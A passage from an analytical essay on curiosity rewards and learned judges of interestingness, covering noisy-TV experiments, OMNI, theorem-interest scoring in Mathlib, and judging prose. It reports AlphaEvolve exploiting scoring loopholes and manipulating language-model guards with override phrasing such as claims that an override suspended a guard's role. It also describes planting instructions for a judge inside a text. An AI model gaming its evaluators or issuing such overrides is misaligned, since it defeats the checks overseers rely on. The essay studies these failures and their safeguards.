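With prediction error as the reward, the agent abandoned the predictable half within a few thousand steps. Its final error is no better than that from guessing one half for every pixel of those pictures, which is √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07.

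### Learning progress and disagreement between models

Learning progress, the repair Schmidhuber adopted in 1991, rewards the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for prediction error. In the grid it did far better than prediction error but still worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to having to estimate learning progress from one picture at a time, by comparing the model's error on a picture before and after training on it. Training on a random picture makes the model slightly better at predicting that picture, so the agent can still be rewarded for noise even though the model gets no better at predicting the next one.

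Their own reward avoids this by training a second network, the critic, to predict how much error will remain at each cell after training. The agent is rewarded only for error above that level. Predicting how hard a picture is to predict is much easier than predicting the picture itself. The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise after about 400 steps. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the predictable half, compared with 43% for random movement.

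Another repair rewards disagreement between models. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained five predictors on different samples of the agent's experience and used the variance of their predictions as the reward. The predictions differ in unfamiliar places. At a random screen, the predictors should all learn to predict the average image, so the variance shrinks even though their errors stay large. In a version of the maze with the TV, this agent did better than one rewarded for prediction error, and without the TV the two did about equally well. The reward also worked on a real robot arm, which after training touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for a random policy and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error.

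*URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that train without an external reward, describes disagreement as not susceptible to the noisy TV, provided the agent has explored the noise thoroughly. Until the predictors have seen enough noise to agree on its average, noise attracts the agent as much as novelty does. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured the resulting loss of exploration in MountainCar, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They added an action that freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers. To measure exploration, they divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited.

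| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on features the agent controls | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

The method in the second row comes from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). It resembles the critic that worked well in the grid, so success in one small environment doesn't reliably predict success in another.

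Noise reduced coverage least for learning progress, but without noise, learning progress covered less ground than disagreement. With noise it covered more, 67% to 61%, but this is weak evidence because there were only five runs per method and the learning-progress runs had a standard deviation of about 15 points. The result in a 3D maze with 2,176 positions is more convincing. There the agent visited about 1,270 positions without noise, 1,434 with a flickering wall, and 1,340 with an action that replaced its view with a random photograph. Hou and colleagues estimated learning progress more carefully than in the grid experiment, by comparing the model's current error with the expected error of an earlier version.

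All these repairs target noise that the agent can't learn. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), which classes TV-watching as reward hacking, describes a repair that would make an agent ignore a screen flipping between a few preset images, but a screen with an endless supply of new images could still trap the agent forever. If the agent could also learn each new image, the screen would keep producing learning progress, as Yudkowsky's encryption device does with compression progress. None of these experiments included such a screen. The closest case is the predictable half of the grid, whose pictures are of no use to anyone, but learning them counted as success in that experiment.

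### OMNI and dull tasks that an agent can learn

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, tested this weakness directly. They argue that even an agent that ignores everything it can't learn will never run out of things that it can learn but that aren't worth learning. It might, for example, keep rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations forever. They say that maximizing a formula for novelty or interest "often leads to undesirable or pathological outcomes", and they cite about 20 earlier works. Elsewhere they write that such formulas "consistently fall short", a stronger claim that is harder to reconcile with the Atari results.

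Their main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. They took 15 tasks that they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, and added 90 dull ones that repeated these, such as collecting between two and ten pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The agent earned a reward for completing whatever task it was given, and the formula determined which task came next. They measured learning progress as the gap between a faster and a slower running average of the agent's success rate. A gap in either direction counts, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.

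OMNI adds a language model as a filter, which in Crafter was GPT-3. The researchers told it which tasks the agent already did well and asked which of the others a person would find interesting. Any task it labeled boring became a thousand times less likely to come up. If all 105 learnable tasks showed equal progress, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would devote 14% of the training to the 15 interesting ones. With a filter that made no mistakes, the share would be over 99%.

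Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The figures are the median number of tasks learned across ten runs.

| Environment | Tasks chosen uniformly | Learning progress | Learning progress plus filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, all 105 learnable tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
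| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, unlimited tasks | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The dull tasks slowed the agent that followed learning progress alone but did not trap it, since it still learned nine of the 15 interesting tasks. The filter also helped with the dull tasks, so following learning progress alone was not the best way to make progress in this environment. The agent with the filter learned about 68 dull tasks and the agent without it about 46, presumably because an agent that can make a stone pickaxe has already learned to collect several pieces of wood.

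This is good evidence that a language model can recognize padding. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with an oracle that applied their own definition of interesting, the results hardly changed. The filter also handled two other kinds of padding, combinations of interesting tasks and rewordings of them. But the researchers had generated all the dull tasks with simple rules, and a rule that removed every task containing a number would have caught the 90 repeats just as well.

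The kitchen result has less to do with interest, because GPT-4 invented the tasks for OMNI while the other two methods drew theirs from a random generator that could chain up to ten conditions. Most of the random tasks were too hard, so the gap between 13 and 2 may mainly reflect GPT-4's ability to suggest feasible tasks.

Nothing in these experiments was optimized to get past the filter. The language model only sorted tasks from a fixed list or proposed its own, which is mild selection. Zhang and colleagues expect the filter to fail under stronger selection. They write that fine-tuning a task generator to score well with the language model might eventually make the model's judgments worthless, and they suggest correcting the model with new human judgments as often as necessary.

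### From OMNI-EPIC to the work of 2026

The next version, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), gave the language model more freedom. The model proposes a task for a simulated robot, and another call to a model writes the program for the simulated world and its reward. A further check compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. In one run that included training the robot, it learned 16 tasks and failed at six. The tasks it learned included crossing a rainbow bridge with gaps and moving segments.

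The final check rejected only one task in that run, so it put almost no pressure on the generator. The generator was also not trained on the check's verdicts, so it could not learn what would pass.

Faldor and colleagues compared the system with a control from which they had removed every request for interesting tasks. The full system did significantly better on two measures. The first converts each task's text and code into a point on a plane and counts the grid cells that contain a point. This measures variety, which a set of nonsense tasks could also have. This comparison used three runs per method and assumed that the robot could solve every task. The second measure counts tasks that the robot learned and that a language model considered interesting. The full system already uses a language model to judge whether tasks are interesting, so this measure partly rewards it for passing a test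 like its own. People who watched the robots agreed with the system's automatic test of success only 73% of the time, so the number of tasks learned is also uncertain.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise a different objection to this approach. They accept that it works in practice, but argue that a language model predicts what a person would want to learn next, which may not help a machine with different abilities and knowledge. The model also can't detect its own limits as a learner. This objection would hold even if nobody optimized against the model's predictions.

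*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) returns to learning progress and has the agent predict its own. The agent is a language model with 248 million parameters. It acts in Little-Zoo, a text world where it can pick things up, grow plants, and feed animals until they grow. A second copy of the model estimates how likely the agent is to achieve each goal, now and at an earlier point in training. The difference between the two estimates is the predicted learning progress, which determines how often the agent practices the goal. The estimates carry over between similar goals, so the agent can predict its progress on goals it has never tried.

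Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, often because the scene lacked something the agent needed, such as water for a plant. Only 0.1%, or about 25 goals, involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind. Within 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. A method that tracked each goal separately never mastered growing carnivores. A third method learned faster than MAGELLAN, but only because the researchers had grouped the goals for it, with all the impossible ones together.

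These goals test whether an agent wastes time on what it can't learn, and none was included because it was dull. MAGELLAN might still avoid the dull goals added in OMNI. An agent that could collect three pieces of wood would probably predict success at collecting four, expect no progress, and move on. But MAGELLAN wouldn't steer an agent away from dull goals that each had to be learned separately, such as memorizing the entries in a random table. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their findings to real-world settings.

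The newest work has not tested such agents under much stronger optimization pressure. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran their tests on short programs, without an agent, and *What makes a theorem interesting?* (November 2026) extended the search for a usable measure to mathematics.

### Novelty search in a maze

Evolutionary search offers a clearer case of one score that both works and fails. It keeps a population of candidates, copies the highest-scoring ones with random changes, and repeats. Novelty search scores each candidate by its distance from the most similar earlier candidates, regardless of progress toward any goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) by evolving controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. They counted two robots as different if the robots ended up in different places.

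In a maze with many dead ends, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs. Search that rewarded robots for ending close to the exit succeeded in only three, because robots scored well by entering dead ends near the exit. Novelty search rewarded robots for ending in new places, so it did not keep favoring dead ends that earlier robots had reached.

Lehman and Stanley then opened the maze's outer wall to see whether robots would earn novelty by wandering off across the empty plain, where every stopping place was new but uninteresting. They did, and novelty search reached the exit in only about one run in 20, no better than the search it had easily beaten in the closed maze. Zhang and colleagues cite the work to illustrate the general danger that an agent will satisfy a novelty measure with many superficially different but trivial solutions.

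Both mazes used the same score. In the closed one, the walls left the robots few trivial ways to be different, and the robots soon ran out of them, which kept the search on interesting behavior. Burda and colleagues explain their success with Atari games similarly, except that the search was constrained by the game designers' choices.

### Stronger optimizers and less protected environments

All these optimizers were weak by the standards of late 2026. The grid agent took 35,000 steps, and each OMNI run in Crafter took about 33 hours on one graphics processor. Except in the systems that generated tasks, the agents also worked in worlds fixed in advance. They could not build an encryption device or fill a disk with hash digests, because no sequence of moves in Crafter does either.

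This makes the failures more informative than the successes. If random images earn the most reward, a stronger agent will find them at least as easily as a weak one. An agent that behaves well may do so only because it hasn't found anything worthless that scores higher, or because its world contains no such thing. Failures caused by a poor estimate are an exception. Learning progress did badly in the grid because the agent measured it from one picture at a time, and a stronger system could measure it better.

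More optimization helped in Super Mario Bros. When Burda and colleagues trained the agent on 2,048 copies of the game at once instead of 128, it explored much more of the game, though the designers had already made every level it reached.

In their experiment with Pong, curious agents controlled both paddles, and the rallies grew longer as the agents improved. Eventually the rallies lasted so long that the game malfunctioned, began cycling through background colors at random, and stopped responding to the agents' actions. Playing well had led the agents to a random screen that nobody had put into the game.

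## Learned judges of interest in mathematics and prose

If no short formula captures what people find interesting, a model trained on their judgments might do better, because it can learn distinctions that nobody knows how to write down. The trained model is still a formula, though a very long one, because its parameters are fixed once training ends and a fixed calculation turns any text into a score.

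Search can find a learned judge's errors despite the judge's length. The model learns from texts that people have judged, and its scores for very different texts are extrapolations. Suppose it overrates one text in a million so badly that these texts outscore every good one. Someone who scores ten texts has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such an error. An optimizer that scores ten million texts will find about ten, and will pick them because the judge overrates them.

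Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe interest as a moving target, because an object stops being interesting once the learner has absorbed it. A judge with fixed parameters gives the thousandth copy of a text the same score as the first, unless its input also includes what came before.

Such judges are easier to test in mathematics than in prose because a computer can check proofs. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) calls mathematics an exceptional case in which the gap between the rewarded objective and the real one can disappear. The gap can disappear once somebody has chosen a statement to prove, but proof checking doesn't help choose one. A machine could list every consequence of the axioms, a method early AI researchers called the British Museum algorithm, but almost none of the resulting true statements would be worth reading.

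### A short statement with a long proof

By one popular criterion, a theorem is interesting if it has a short statement and a long proof, as Fermat's Last Theorem does. *What makes a theorem interesting?* cites the system in *Learning to discover interesting mathematics* (Patel et al., 2026) as an example that relies on the ratio of proof length to statement length.

Hash chains yield theorems that score high on this criterion but interest nobody. Consider the claim that, in the SHA-256 chain starting from the number 1, the first bit of the 10^12th link is 0. Either this claim or its negation is a theorem, and a processor core can find out which in about 28 hours. The statement needs only the definition of SHA-256 and a few more symbols, but the only known proof works through the chain, so written out in full it has at least 10^12 steps. Changing 10^12 to 10^15 makes the proof a thousand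 times longer and leaves the statement the same length, so the ratio of proof length to statement length has no practical limit.

Nobody has shown that a short proof is impossible, but the forger needs only that no one can find one. A stronger objection is that Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can accept a calculation it has carried out itself, so the written proof could in principle be a single line and the ratio would be tiny. But the same would happen to any theorem whose proof is mostly calculation, and a measure that counted the checker's work instead would give the hash theorem its enormous score again.

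Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention a proposal that an object is interesting if it is hard to reach and so shows other agents how much effort went into it. A defender could call the hash theorem impressive for this reason, but the same is true of every bit of every such chain.

The criterion also fails in the opposite direction. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines, as Silvère Gangloff points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* Gangloff adds that a reformulation that states no new fact can be very valuable if it shortens many other proofs.

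### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff's own approach is to learn from choices that mathematicians have already made. The main data come from Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics for Lean. Three kinds of evidence show that somebody singled out a theorem:

- **Marked.** The contributors who wrote a file listed the theorem among its main results. There are 3,205 of these.
- **Listed.** The theorem appears on one of four curated lists, such as Freek Wiedijk's "100 theorems".
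- **Named.** The documentation calls it by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. There are 1,684 of these.

The three groups barely overlap. For each group, Gangloff fits a score

I(x) = w_1 φ_1(x) + … + w_K φ_K(x),

where each φ is the theorem's percentile within its subfield on some feature, and each w is a weight. The features include the size of the statement, the size of the proof, and the height of the tower of earlier results on which the proof rests. The method assumes that the more interesting a theorem is to a group, the more likely the group is to single it out. This can fail, for instance when an author highlights a theorem because it is useful for teaching.

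The test measures how often the score ranks a selected theorem above an unselected one from the same subfield, using files not used to fit the weights. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height of the tower of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
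| All features available once the theorem is proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model that sees only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All those features plus the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The language model, Qwen2.5-32B, was not trained on Mathlib's selections. Gangloff asked it how significant working mathematicians would consider each result. When the prompt also included the proof, the model did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems, and better on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes its advantage on the lists to its having learned which results textbooks and surveys treat as landmarks.

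Despite the hash theorem, the proof-to-statement ratio is therefore a fair guide to theorems that people have already chosen to write down. Later use adds nothing to the other features, which is convenient for a machine that must judge a theorem as soon as it proves it.

Gangloff also asked how far the three groups share one taste. The measure is the share of a group's above-chance accuracy that survives when a common set of weights replaces its own. For marked theorems, the common weights score 0.758, so the share is

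(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) ≈ 91%.

It is 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. The common weights favor proofs that are long relative to their statements, rest on a deep chain of results, and draw on several subfields. These features revealed no distinct tastes among subfields, but individual authors had small, stable preferences.

Some of this carries over to other communities. On the "100 theorems" formalized in Metamath, another proof library, weights from Mathlib scored 0.769, against 0.778 for weights fitted to Metamath itself. But they ranked results with ordinary names, such as the commutative law, below unnamed results (0.416), so a machine with these weights would undervalue elementary laws that everybody uses.

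When Gangloff fitted the weights to earlier versions of the curated lists, they also predicted later choices. The theorems that curators added over the next two and a half years had a median rank around the 88th percentile. In a further test on 1,418 papers posted after the release of the language models involved, both the features and the language model predicted which results authors would state in their introductions. Both did better than on older papers, so neither's accuracy depended on earlier exposure to the papers.

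Main definitions were much harder to pick out. Features available at the start scored only 0.609, and the language model scored 0.549. Later use was a better indicator, at 0.677, presumably because the point of a definition is what people can do with it.

### Dull variants of good theorems

People chose to formalize or publish all these theorems, so the results concern description and mild selection. Gangloff's most demanding test is closer to what an optimizer faces. For each of 1,467 singled-out theorems, a language model wrote dull variants, such as special cases, weaker versions and routine generalizations. The features ranked the original first in 62% of groups, compared with 45% for the language-model judge and 26% for a random choice.

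Most of this success came from information leaking through one kind of feature, which measured how improbable the statement was under a language model given the preceding text in the file. Authors write that text to lead up to the theorem they kept, so it helps identify the original. Without these features, the original ranked first in only 33% of groups, against 21% by chance. Weights fitted without one type of variant did little better than chance on that type. For special cases, they tended to rank the variant above the original.

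The variants were not even written to deceive the judge, but the hash theorem could be, because its author can adjust each feature. Splitting the proof into a chain of lemmas gives the theorem a very high tower of earlier results. Gangloff's weights penalize a theorem that closely resembles the results its proof uses, as the claim about the last link resembles the lemma about the link before it. But the author can restate the lemmas in other terms. Percentiles cap the reward, so a trillion-step proof counts for no more than the longest proof in its subfield, but that is enough to tie with the deepest theorems there.

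A language model would probably reject the hash theorem in its plain form because the statement mentions a hash function. But the forger could disguise the theorem as number theory. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that any claim of this kind is equivalent to the claim that some polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. The equation would be long and ugly, though, so a good judge might still reject it.

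### Difficulty and interest

Language models have a weakness that would help this forger. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to think about competition problems for at least a minute each, then rate each for interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. The 18 problems included hand-written variants and two controls. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

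The models' average ratings of interest correlated fairly well with people's. R², the share of the variation in people's ratings that a model's ratings explained, ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. Two halves of the human group had an R² of 0.72 with each other, so the best models matched people about as well as the two halves matched each other.

The models' ratings of interest were more closely tied to their ratings of difficulty than people's were. The R² between the two ratings was 0.47 for a typical person and 0.9 or more for the models trained to reason at length. This hardly matters on ordinary contest problems, because harder problems are often more interesting. But an optimizer rewarded for high ratings from such a model could make its problems harder without making them more interesting, for example by asking for a bit of a long hash chain. The study used only 18 problems and models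 from 2025, so it points to a possible kind of error but doesn't measure how today's judges perform.

*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026) has an AI referee score each conjecture from 1 to 3 for interest and separately for ambition, where 1 means a routine exercise and 3 a major open problem. The referee can search the literature and must raise its objections before deciding whether the conjecture is worth pursuing. Separate scales help only if the model can use them independently, which Mishra and colleagues' reasoning models failed to do.

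### Measures evolved by a machine

A computer can also search for a formula that leads to good mathematics, instead of learning to judge from ratings. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a system that starts from a few basic concepts, combines them into new ones and tries to prove conjectures about them. A measure of interest, written as a short program, decides which concepts to develop. A language model repeatedly rewrote the best programs. Each program's score was the number of known definitions and theorems that the system rediscovered with it in 60 seconds, out of 180 from number theory or 67 about a finite field.

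| Measure of interest | From zero and successor | From basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Novelty | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Few construction steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Written by GPT-4o in one attempt | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Evolved | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved with a library of reusable parts | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The evolved measures were much better than the hand-written ones and led the system from basic arithmetic to powers and prime numbers. They still overrated some concepts. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the best measures scored "equals", which is useful early on, far too high, and that the system then produced too many redundant or vacuous statements.

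The scoring rule allowed this because a rediscovered concept earned one point and a vacuous statement earned zero, so the system lost only the time it spent producing junk. Subtracting points for junk would require a way to recognize it. The rule also gave no credit for good concepts missing from the list of known ones, so it could not reward new discoveries.

### AlphaEvolve and flawed scoring programs

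Even when a problem has an exact goal, an optimizer can exploit the program that checks the answer. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models rewrite computer programs and a separate program scores the results. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried the system on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23 and equaled it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

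Georgiev and colleagues also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the scoring. Some loopholes arose because the scoring checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the checker tests it only at multiples of 1/1000. The function −sin²(1000πx) would pass because it is zero at all of those points, even though it is negative everywhere between them.

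Loopholes also came from using cheap language models in scoring. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden function by questioning a language model that had access to it but was instructed never to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found questions that made the model reveal the formula, and its best programs then competed on how quickly they could extract it. Restricting the model to yes-or-no answers closed the loophole, but many of those answers were wrong.

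A second experiment used a logic puzzle in which three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about Door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions. Cheap language models played the guards, and AlphaEvolve's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements. Within minutes it found a strategy that should always win $110, but it averaged $83 because the guards made mistakes on the complicated questions, which AlphaEvolve then began to reword.

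| Approach | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Logically correct question | $83 |
| The same question, worded more carefully | $94 |
| Request to answer as the truthful guard would | $98 |
| Claim that a system error requires a truthful answer | $103 |
| Announcement that an override has suspended the guard's role | $110 |

The notes AlphaEvolve generated along the way include a proposal that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". The last approach gets a perfect score by making every guard a truth-teller, which removes the puzzle. Nobody had trained AlphaEvolve to deceive language models. It needed only a score and many attempts, which an optimizer working against a learned judge of interest would also have.

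Better scoring programs prevent many of these failures. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves it to mathematicians to design scores that reflect the mathematics they intend, and to supply the proofs. Mathematicians can design such scores when they know exactly what they want, such as a larger set or a denser packing, but they can't say exactly what they mean by "interesting".

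### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists argued that mathematics as a whole faces a similar problem. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems used to be good landmarks because solving one almost always produced new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies that treat these problems as benchmarks can get solutions without that process, and the medalists warn that mass-producing true or false statements could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

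This is Goodhart's law in its causal form. Solutions went together with understanding because people had to gain understanding to find them. Much of the benefit came even without a solution. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He failed, but discovered that if you list the nth powers and keep taking differences between neighbors, you eventually get the constant n!.

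In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. No individual can fully absorb the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and mathematicians routinely build on theorems they haven't digested. If machines produce proofs that take a whole community to interpret, that may push people to decide what is worth understanding.

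In the second response, M. Levent Doğan accepts the distinction between results and understanding but uses it to criticize the profession. Universities had been counting papers and citations for decades, so the proxy was already a target before AI arrived. AI companies have only become very efficient at meeting it.

Georgiev and colleagues' work supports part of Nguyen's case. On a problem about sets of points in finite spaces, AlphaEvolve found a promising but very complicated construction. The researchers simplified it by hand and arrived at a better one, which became the subject of a separate paper by Tao. The machine's output led to human insight because someone had the time and interest to work on it. Nguyen's defense of truths that nobody understands is weaker. He limits it to truths that people find useful, but a checked proof shows only that a theorem is true, and the hash theorem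 is true too.

Famous problems have limited the damage so far, because people chose them for good reasons long before anyone used them as benchmarks. A machine that also chose its own problems would lose that protection and need a judge of which problems are interesting.

### Judging prose

Prose is harder to judge than mathematics. No program can check a novel the way Lean checks a proof, so the score depends entirely on the judge's opinion. The features that worked best in Mathlib, such as how many layers of earlier results a theorem builds on, also have no clear counterpart in fiction.

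In a sample of 20,144 ordinary mathematical papers, Gangloff tested methods for picking out the results that authors stated in their introductions. Features of the statement scored 0.529, barely better than guessing, and features of the proof scored 0.626. The language-model judge scored 0.669, and adding the statement features did not improve its score. These results suggest that simple formulas become less useful as formal structure disappears, so a learned judge of prose would probably get little help from them.

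A learned judge of prose might reward the marks of good writing, such as unusual images and a confident tone, because these go together with good writing in its training data. An optimizer could then supply the marks without any story or thought behind them. Reasoning models in Mishra and colleagues' study made the same mistake when they treated difficulty, which often accompanies interest, as nearly the same thing as interest.

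A text can also contain messages aimed at its judge. The messages that changed the guards' behavior in AlphaEvolve's puzzle were ordinary English. A story could include a letter announcing that the contest is over and that this entry has won, and a careless judge might treat it as an instruction. Formal mathematics offers less room for this. Gangloff even hid the theorems' names from the language models so that fame could not influence them, but a judge of stories has to read the words.

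Requiring a text to be logically deep as well as highly rated would not help. A language model chooses each word at random from the likely ones, and a forger could use the bits of the 4,000 hash digests to make these choices. The result, like the text made from stock sentences, would be about as deep as the digests, at least relative to the model, but it would read like the model's other writing and get similar ratings.

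Human judges are an imperfect standard too. In 1944 the Australian magazine *Angry Penguins* devoted an issue to the poems of Ern Malley, whom the poets James McAuley and Harold Stewart had invented. They said they had written all his poems in an afternoon, partly from phrases they found by opening books at random. The magazine's editor had believed Malley was a major poet. Some readers still admire the poems and argue that the hoaxers wrote better than they intended.

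That reply is worth taking seriously, because a text can have merits its author didn't plan. But it depends on people continuing to read the poems and find things in them. An optimizer's text would deserve the same defense if readers kept returning to it after learning how it was made, and a high score from a model is no evidence that they would.

### Retraining, pooling and human review

When a judge overrates a text, the usual remedy is to show the text to people, record their verdict and retrain the judge. This fixes known failures but can carry over poorly to new ones. In Gangloff's experiment with dull variants, weights trained to reject the other types of variant were close to useless on the type left out, because they had learned how the language model built each type rather than what made the original better. Retraining therefore has to continue for as long as the optimizer runs,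 as OMNI also suggests for its filter. It makes the judge progressively harder to fool only if people find the failures about as fast as the optimizer does.

Several judges are harder to fool than one if they make different mistakes. If each of three judges overrates one text in a thousand, and their errors are independent, all three overrate the same text only once in a billion. If they all overrate the same texts, the rate stays at one in a thousand. Gangloff found that two language models from different companies agreed closely, which suggests that adding a second one would give little protection. Combining a language model with the computed features looks more promising, because in Mathlib the two did better together than either did alone. The plain hash theorem would score well on several of the features and badly with the language model. The combination should require a good score from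 each, because with a simple sum an optimizer could make up for a low score from one with a high score from the other.

Pooling also preserves disagreement. Mishra and colleagues measured how far ratings would have to move, on average, along the 100-point scale to turn the models' distribution into the human one. Two halves of the human group differed by 9.5 points. GPT-5 differed from people by 21.2, and the closest single model by 12.4. The best pools came within about 9.1 on problems that were not used to select them. Adding more models tended to make the match worse, probably because models from the same family give similar ratings. Such a pool would help a publisher who wanted books that some readers love, since an average rating can favor books that nobody minds. The study did not test whether an optimizer could exploit the pool.

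Human review is the strongest safeguard against failures that are obvious once seen. Anyone would reject the hash theorem, and Georgiev and colleagues noticed AlphaEvolve's tricks by reading its programs. But machines already produce conjectures faster than anyone can read them, so people can review only a small selection chosen by the judge. They will catch worthless texts that the judge ranked highly, but they will never see good ones that it ranked too low. Reading a random sample of low-scoring texts would help find some of these, though it would require much dull reading.

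Gangloff suggests keeping new definitions provisionally and judging them by how much they are used. This delays judgment until there is better evidence, but the use has to come from others, because a system that writes both a definition and the theorems that use it can make the definition look arbitrarily useful.
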